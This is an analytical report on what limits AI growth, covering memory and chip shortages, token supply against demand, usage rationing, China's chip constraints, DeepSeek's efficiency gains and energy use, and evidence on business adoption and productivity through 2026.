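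AI companies are already outbidding phone makers for memory. *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, attributes the record fall to memory costs. In December, IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, while the average price would rise by 16.5% in 2027, to $682, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC also expects computer makers to ship 227 million PCs in 2027, the fewest since 2005, and expects no relief until late 2028, according to *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026).

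AI companies can't increase their memory supply for long by outbidding other buyers. IDC estimates that multiyear contracts and AI orders already absorb about half of the world's memory capacity. If AI companies took all the rest, their supply would only double. The computing power of new AI chips doubles about every nine months, so if each unit of computing power kept needing the same amount of memory, the extra supply would last less than a year. After that, growth would depend on new factories or on chips that do more with each gigabyte.

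### Growth in total computing power

Computing power has kept growing quickly despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. That total corresponds to 5.9 million physical chips, only 31% more than Nvidia sold in 2025, so much of the growth comes from faster chips.

Google's chips, known as TPUs, show a similar pattern. Their supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, but the combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). Epoch AI also found signs, though not statistically significant ones, that the growth of new capacity has slowed further since 2024. Buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in its sales by the end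 of July.

The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows because they use only part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Soon afterwards, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's total. Epoch AI does not expect AI progress to stop at that point, since even flat spending would add chips for years, but the leading developers' computing power would grow more slowly.

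### Why reading and writing strain different parts of a chip

A shortage of memory matters most when a model is writing its answers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world could produce with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the newest in wide use at the end of 2025. By then Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of them, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them were running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, in racks of 72 chips that work together.

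A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, so the rack can load the parameters from memory and use them on thousands of tokens together. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the rack has to load the parameters again, along with stored results from the earlier text (the *KV cache*). Each stage takes roughly as long as the arithmetic or the data movement, whichever is slower.

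Kimi's parameters occupy 500 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so loading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000 in reply. The speed of reading their requests is limited by arithmetic, which takes about 100 milliseconds, while moving the data takes only one. The speed of writing the replies is limited by memory, because the rack must load the parameters 1,000 times. Those loads take 868 milliseconds, and fetching the users' stored results takes about 50 more, while the arithmetic takes no more than 50.

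Operators can use the idle parts of the rack by reading one group's requests while writing another group's replies. For requests of this length, a group of *B* users then takes

*time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (moving data)*

The 869 milliseconds barely change with the number of users sharing the parameters, so larger groups are more efficient until the two quantities are equal, at about 869 users. Beyond that, adding users only makes everyone wait longer. At the best size, the rack would write roughly 670,000 tokens a second.

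Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and estimated that chips reach about 65% of their rated speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. It also allowed for a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. With these adjustments, a GB200 rack writes about 400,000 tokens a second. The total for all the chips depends heavily on the length of the requests:

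| Input tokens per request | Typical use | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | An average request from a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | A long coding session | 500 million |

All three cases assume 1,000 tokens of output. The longest input is 16 times as long as the shortest but cuts output by a factor of 40, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which makes the amount of computation grow faster than the length of the text.

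The total leaves out older chips and those of other makers, which together had 60% of the world's AI computing power. But it also assumes that no chips are used for training or experiments. Heim cited reports that research and development takes about 60% of AI companies' computing power. If that holds everywhere and the omitted chips serve users equally well, the two errors cancel out, because the total counts 40% of the world's AI computing power and the same share would be serving users.

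### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI projected that the supply of tokens would grow 3.4-fold a year if the size of models and requests stayed fixed. To estimate demand, it used figures from Google, which processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and from the newsletter Exponential View, which puts the total for all providers at around 5 billion. Both figures include input and output tokens, and have grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

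At these growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples every year. If supply starts at 20 billion tokens a second and demand at 200 million, demand catches up in a little over four years. If supply starts at 6 billion and demand at 4 billion, it catches up in less than five months. Assuming long coding sessions and the highest estimate of demand, supply was already far too small. The ranges are too wide to tell when a shortage would begin, or whether it already had.

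The evidence on demand is weak in other ways too. Many of Google's tokens are in search summaries, and outsiders don't know the size of the model that writes them. Apple's figure of $300 a day is a limit on what some engineers may spend, and their actual spending may be lower. Falling prices and better small models have also encouraged people to use more tokens.

A deeper problem with using token counts to measure demand is that Google can only count the tokens its chips have processed, so tenfold growth means that its supply also grew tenfold. Some of that growth must have come from better software, smaller models or spare capacity. The count leaves out requests that users gave up on or never made because of limits. Usage limits and prices are therefore better evidence of a shortage.

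For at least one kind of work, supply has since grown faster than the May projection. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power had grown 2.6-fold. It measured this capacity with a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. If demand is still growing tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply is now rising about 2.2-fold a year.

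The estimate of 500 million tokens a second is probably also too low for coding agents. Epoch AI treated each request as new, but an agent sends mostly the same text at every step, so a rack can reuse stored results. In a benchmark of coding work by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), racks could do this for more than 95% of the input. They would still have to load those results from memory for each token they write, so a memory shortage would limit their output. Long agent tasks now dominate commercial inference, according to Quilici and colleagues.

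### How AI companies rationed use

In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, the head of its coding product had said that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as its coding assistant Codex reached four million weekly users. Scientific American links the closure to the shortage, but OpenAI may have had other reasons.

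Flat-rate subscriptions make rationing almost inevitable, because someone who uses a language model ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. A heavy user of email, by contrast, costs the provider little more than a light one. Companies could raise prices instead, but Heim thinks they preferred limits so that everyone could keep using the product.

Epoch AI reported that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and late May. This increase is strong evidence of a shortage, because newer chips do more work per dollar and would normally push down the rent on older ones. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium.

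Ordinary users did not necessarily pay more. After OpenAI's price cut in July, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about a twenty-fifth as much per output token as the larger GPT-5.5 had in May. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that a shortage would make the largest models expensive while everyday users moved to small ones that keep improving. Limiting customers' use also leaves more chips for research, so a shortage can reduce a company's revenue well before it slows the development of new models.

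### China has the electricity but not the chips

China had about 3,350 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, roughly 430 GW more than a year earlier. Much of the new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum. The IEA's 2025 projections imply that Chinese data centres will draw an average of only 20 GW more in 2030 than in 2024. Even at a quarter of full output, the power plants added in 2024 could supply five times that increase.

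Chips are much harder for China to get. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and works with allies to restrict the machines that make them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's total by the end of 2025.

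Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Memory supply is the main limit on its production. Half of the 1.5 million chips it is expected to make use slower memory, and just over a third depend on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei uses the slower memory in chips designed to process input, a task limited by calculation, and saves the faster memory for chips that generate output. Epoch AI also says that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

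Plentiful electricity makes up for some of this, because it lets China run less efficient chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2 with the same equipment would take about 3.1 GW, which China could probably supply, and more than a year and a half of Huawei's entire production.

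Chinese models are closer to the lead than China's share of chips would suggest. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that they had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have parameters that anyone can download. They were four months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*).

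Since 2022 China has obtained about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. If the size of training runs depended only on that total and grew fivefold a year, Chinese developers would reach each size about 15 months after American ones. The actual lag in capability is about half that or less. Chinese developers can copy methods that others have already paid to discover, and American chips also serve customers around the world. The shortage may therefore affect China's AI services more than its best models. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower prices and fewer paying customers could also explain the gap.

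China's experience is good evidence that extra electricity cannot replace missing chips, but much weaker evidence that chips matter more than electricity in general, because China also differs from the United States in its software, investors and access to foreign customers. A large change in chip exports would be a better test. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If Chinese developers received that many chips and quickly caught up with no change in their electricity supply, that would be much clearer evidence that a lack of chips had held them back.

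## DeepSeek and the effect of efficiency on total demand

Developers who cannot buy more chips can try to get more out of the ones they have. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V3, a language model it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time, and cost $5.576 million to train. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture.

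### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.6 million for training V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. About 96% of those hours went to the main stage of training, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The rest went to training V3 to handle longer texts and to fine-tuning. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the training of R1. Many people compared the $5.6 million with the whole budgets of American developers, which include all of these kinds of spending.

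Another company's training run makes a fairer comparison. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used about twelve times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months earlier and performed worse than V3. If each H800 needed the same 1,700 watts as the chips in Meta's cluster, training V3 used about 4.7 gigawatt-hours of electricity, a tenth of the 47 gigawatt-hours used for Llama. The saving on a single run was large, though much smaller than the headlines suggested.

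### How DeepSeek saved computing power

Most of the saving came from a design known as a *mixture of experts*. Llama uses every parameter to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them are divided into groups called experts. For each token, each layer that uses this design scores 256 experts and runs only the best eight, plus one that runs every time. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion parameters per token, though the chips still have to store all 671 billion. This means it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size.

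The design wastes computing power if the model keeps choosing the same experts, because some chips are overloaded while others wait. DeepSeek kept the load even during training by lowering the scores of overused experts and raising those of underused ones. Earlier developers had usually penalised the model for uneven choices, which could make it less capable.

Three other techniques helped:

- DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where Meta had used 16-bit ones.
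- It scheduled the work so that chips calculated while they exchanged data, which made up for the H800's slower links.
- It compressed the stored results that a model consults as it writes. This reduces the memory they take by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), and makes the model cheaper to run.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares and what followed

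On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss in any company's history (Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025)). The training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model had been public for a month, but its R1 model was new. By that Monday DeepSeek's app had also overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, Utility Dive reported.

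Investors feared that if a good model needed so few chips, technology companies would buy fewer of them and use less electricity. Shares in the power company Vistra fell more than 28%, and shares in Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, fell nearly 21%, according to S&P Global. Analysts at Jefferies pointed out that AI accounted for about three quarters of the growth in most forecasts of American electricity demand.

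Others expected the opposite. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI stock rout* thought technology companies would keep buying all the chips they could, because demand still exceeded supply. Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Altman had an interest in believing this, but sales since then have supported it. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Orders for gas turbines and the electricity use of AI-focused data centres also rose sharply in 2025. Developers did not cut their training budgets either. Training costs have been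 rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026).

Investors were therefore wrong to expect orders to fall. But these figures don't prove that DeepSeek's methods increased demand, since orders might have grown even faster without those methods.

### How much energy a task takes

The effect of efficiency on electricity use depends on two quantities:

*total energy = number of tasks × average energy per task*

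Google put the median text request to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in 2025, and OpenAI put the average ChatGPT request at 0.34 Wh. Researchers at Microsoft calculated a median of 0.34 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The IEA (2026) reports these figures and also used a public benchmark to compare ways of running one model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers.

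The last column of the table shows how much electricity 10 billion such tasks a day would use in a year. People make roughly that many internet searches a day worldwide.

| Task | Energy per task | 10 billion a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text request | 0.24 Wh | 0.9 TWh |
| 70-billion-parameter model, plain answer | 0.05 Wh | 0.2 TWh |
| Same model as an agent, without reasoning | 1.14 Wh | 4 TWh |
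| Same model, with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | 28 TWh |
| Same model as an agent, with reasoning | 50 Wh | 183 TWh |

The rows for the 70-billion-parameter model count only the chips' electricity, and the model ran without the tuning a company would do for its customers. The two agent figures are estimates for a job in which the model runs four to six times. The ratios are more reliable than the exact values. An answer with reasoning used about 150 times as much energy as a plain answer, and an agent with reasoning used about 1,000 times as much. Generating a video can also take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating a short text.

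The IEA estimates that replacing all internet searches with chatbot queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025. This assumes a generous 1 Wh per query, to cover some heavier requests. Simple questions to a chatbot therefore don't threaten the electricity supply, but the same number of agent tasks, at 50 Wh each, would use more than a third as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2025.

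A small share of heavy tasks can dominate the total. Suppose every task needs one unit of energy, and then 1% of them come to need 1,000 units. The average becomes

*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99*

Total energy use rises elevenfold even though the number of tasks is unchanged, and the heavy 1% of tasks accounts for 91% of the total. DeepSeek V3's design reduced the energy needed for each token, but DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, generates far more tokens.

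### How fast the cost is falling

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy per Gemini request in the year to May 2025. Better chips explain only a little of this, since the work they do per watt has improved by 30 to 40% a year. Better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Together, chips and algorithms give a nearly fourfold improvement a year. The rest must come from other changes, such as using smaller models for easy requests, handling more requests at once and reusing stored results.

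Prices have fallen at a similar rate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a model has just reached a score for the first time, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

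These figures apply to a buyer who wants the same quality every year and always switches to the cheapest model, but most buyers do neither. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the quality-adjusted price of tokens fell by only about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than token prices fell. The exact rate is uncertain because Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, but the result is a better guide to electricity use than the earlier figures, since electricity use depends on the models people actually run.

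### The rebound effect

When a service becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. Normally the extra use cancels only part of the resources saved. If it cancels more than was saved, total resource use rises, which is called the Jevons paradox.

AI's total energy use rises if the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the energy per task falls. The outcome depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If prices fall in step with energy per task, total energy use rises when the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold fall in both would lead to about 32 times as many tasks (10 to the power of 1.5), and total energy use would roughly triple. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of tasks would only about triple, and total energy use would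 fall by about two thirds.

DeepSeek's methods save chips as well as electricity, so they can greatly reduce the price of a task. A chip that did the same work with half the electricity would reduce the price much less. A large site spends only about a quarter as much each year on electricity as on servers, so halving its electricity use would reduce the combined cost by only 10%. Customers would have to double their use in response to a 10% price cut to cancel the electricity saving. But if the grid connection limits a site, its owner may use the spare electricity to run more chips, which would cancel the saving without any change in price.

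Revenue gives a rough idea of the elasticity. If a company cuts its prices and its revenue rises, the number of tasks must have grown by more than the price fell. The IEA reports that revenue at the major model providers rose fivefold in a year, while prices for a given quality were falling quickly. That fits an elasticity above 1, but the evidence is weak because the providers also had three times as many users and better models, which would have increased use even at constant prices.

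### Will efficiency remove the energy limit?

Efficiency could remove the electricity limit if demand for AI levelled off, which it might because people can read only so many answers a day. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, even the 183 TWh needed for 10 billion daily agent tasks would fall to less than 2 TWh in two years.

Demand seems unlikely to level off that soon. Agents can work without a person waiting for each answer, so human attention doesn't limit how many run. Developers also have a strong reason to use what they save to run more computation. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

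The evidence so far suggests that efficiency raises demand until supply runs short again. In early 2026 the price of renting chips rose and companies rationed use, even though the cost of a given level of performance was falling quickly. But a power shortage would harm AI progress less than this implies, because when supply is fixed, extra demand raises prices rather than electricity use, and each gain in efficiency lets developers do more with the electricity they have.

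Chip rents and grid connections would be the best evidence of whether efficiency was removing the limit. If it were, rents would fall and developers would give up connections they had reserved, while AI use kept growing. If rents fell and developers gave up connections but AI use stopped growing, the cause would be weak demand.

Price cuts offer a more direct test, though only the companies have the data to run it. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, it could have compared the change in Luna's use with the change for models whose prices stayed the same. If Luna's use grew by a larger factor than its price fell, and the extra use was not just work moved from other models, the elasticity was above 1.

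AI companies have not published how they divide their electricity among different kinds of work, but simple requests account for very little of it. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which would need an average of 35 MW at 0.34 Wh each. OpenAI had 600 MW of computing capacity in 2024 and about 1,900 MW in 2025, so at least 94% of it was idle or doing other work, such as training, generating video or running agents.

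## The 2025 report that 95% of company AI projects earned nothing

Chips and electricity limit AI only while customers want more of it than companies can supply. The best-known evidence that businesses gain little from AI is a report from the summer of 2025, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). It reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it. The report came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that builds infrastructure for AI agents.

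### What the 95% counts

Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% refers to tools built for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts. About 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had successfully implemented one.

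The remaining 95% therefore includes 40% that had never looked into this kind of tool and another 40% that had looked into one but not tried it. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. Most coverage missed this, including Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail* (2025), which repeated the claim that 95% of organisations were seeing no return. The report's own summary makes this mistake easy, since it describes the 5% as a share of pilots. The figure also excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 50% of organisations had piloted and 40% had implemented.

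The report defines success in two ways. In the main text, a tool succeeds if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it has to be in use beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets, and the researchers looked for a return six months after the pilot. A tool that saved a little money, or whose savings nobody had measured, could easily count as a failure. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short and that their success rates may therefore be too low.

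Another of the report's findings is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate. Tools developed with outside suppliers reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%, so the overall rate would be at least about a third. Deployment is an easier test to pass than a marked effect on profit, so the headline figure depends heavily on how failure is defined.

The sample is also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it is two or three organisations. Even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and this one wasn't random, because the organisations had volunteered to talk.

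Critics also pointed to a conflict of interest. The report attributes the failures to tools that don't remember or learn from feedback, and recommends AI agents that do. RCR Wireless' *Seven takeaways from the Gen AI Divide report everybody's talking about* noted that NANDA works on such agents, and the report names NANDA's system as part of the solution.

There is little evidence of how much the report moved markets. Gangtokian, an Indian news site, described the findings as "already rippling through markets" but gave no share prices. Any effect on investment was brief. In April 2026 the IEA expected the largest technology companies to increase their capital expenditure by another 75% that year.

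### Better measures of adoption

The US Census Bureau runs the most representative survey of AI use by businesses. Every two weeks it questions about 200,000 businesses from a group of 1.2 million, so each one answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

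The bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", which includes office work such as accounting and marketing. The share jumped to 17.3% because of the new question, and had risen to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That month, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". This made little difference to the next two results, which were 24.2% and 25.0%.

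The survey already caused one false alarm in September 2025, when the investment company Apollo published a chart in which AI use by large firms appeared to be falling. On the broader question, use by firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

Surveys of executives give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in mid-2026, more than a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Of these respondents, 37% credited AI with some positive effect on earnings, far above NANDA's 5%, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*. Both the 37% figure and most of NANDA's results are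 based on respondents' opinions.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards, measures AI adoption by payments rather than opinions, counting a business as an adopter if it paid for any AI product during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the figures for October 2026. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, but *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, presents a similar figure as a share of all businesses.

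Other surveys count people who use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of workers, and *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) reports results from a Census survey of households.

| Source | Who and what it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees, any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
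| Allen | US workers, generative AI for work | about 41% (November 2025) |
| Kharazian | Ramp's business customers, any payment in the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| USAFacts | US adults, use by anyone in the household, last two months | 57% (June 2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, current use | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | Survey respondents, regular use somewhere in their organisation | nearly 90% (May to June 2026) |

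Much of the spread comes from whether a survey counts firms or people. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees, which is much closer to the 41% of workers. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from employees who use AI without their employer's knowledge. Challapally and colleagues found that workers at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription.

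The surveys also set different thresholds for use. Ramp counts a company as an adopter if it pays for AI, whether it has one unused chatbot subscription or programmers who run agents all day, but doesn't count companies that rely on free tools. None of these percentages measures how much AI people use, which determines how many chips AI companies need.

Revenue is better evidence on that. According to the IEA's April 2026 figures, the major model providers' revenue had grown fivefold in a year while their active users tripled. Revenue per user rose by about two thirds, so growth came from heavier or more expensive use as well as from new customers. But the IEA warned that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often and how deeply people use AI.

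### Why productivity has barely moved

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also judge from national statistics that AI's effect on American productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that were at work before generative AI spread.

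These results are compatible with wide use, because most users don't use AI for long. The executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Suppose 40% of all workers used AI that much and it saved each of them half an hour in a 40-hour week. Output per hour would rise by about

*0.4 × (0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.5%*

A gain of that size, spread over three years, would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In November 2026, economists advising Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve described business use of AI as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

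Heavy AI use is concentrated in a few firms and in engineering. In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, less than the price of one ordinary chatbot subscription. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If programmers made up 2% of a country's workforce and became 50% more productive, the country's output per worker would rise by only about 1%.

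Some benefits don't appear in productivity statistics. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, so if competition forces firms to pass on their savings as lower prices, their measured productivity may not rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it. Most of the tools they use are free or nearly free, so AI companies don't receive this value as revenue.

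### The argument from earlier technologies

Optimists argue that the gains will come later, as they did with electricity. Factories in the late nineteenth century drove all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of that decade.

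AI seems to fit the pattern. A *general purpose technology* raises productivity across the economy for many years. Carollo and colleagues say such a technology spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving, and they cite earlier work that found all three features in AI. A bank that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form and approval step is much like the factory with one big motor.

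The argument's weakness is that low productivity today would look the same if AI were simply less useful than its developers hope. People also remember electricity and computers because they succeeded, and forget technologies whose gains never came. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them predicted 2.25%. But American businesses have misjudged AI before. In 2023 they expected the share of them using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%, although their more recent forecasts have been accurate, according to a US government study reported by TechInformed.

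Even if the optimists are right, the gains may come too late for today's investors. AI servers last about five years. If firms need fifteen years to reorganise, the companies that bought chips in 2026 will have to replace them twice before most of the gains appear.

### How weak adoption could stall AI

Weak adoption could slow AI progress. Customers who saw little return would cancel contracts or switch to cheaper models, revenue would disappoint investors, and developers would have less money for data centres. Computing power would then grow more slowly and new models would improve less quickly, giving customers even less reason to pay.

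The late-2026 evidence only partly supports the first step. Most firms report no measurable return, but most also spend very little on AI, so they have little to cancel. Heavy users are the firms that matter to AI companies, and surveys of average firms provide almost no information about heavy users' returns.

There is no sign yet of widespread cancellation. The share of businesses using AI is still rising in both the Census and Ramp data. Spending by Ramp's customers reached a record in October, but it grew by only 1.65% that month. The major providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, which averages about 14% a month. The comparison is imperfect because Ramp covers only some American businesses and one month may be unusual, but the slowdown is large enough to matter.

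In October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic while the average price of a token fell by 21%, so businesses must have bought over a quarter more tokens. Selling that many more tokens for little more revenue is bad for AI companies' finances, even though it keeps their chips in use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some firms have made cheaper models the default for all their staff.

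Despite the growth of agents, Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' token use still falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. Agents may do hours of work for each request, but people seem to start most of that work. If so, human attention still limits how much AI businesses buy.

The later steps have not happened. Investment was still rising in 2026, and AI companies had more demand than their chips could serve. Demand would have to fall by more than that excess before any chips sat idle.

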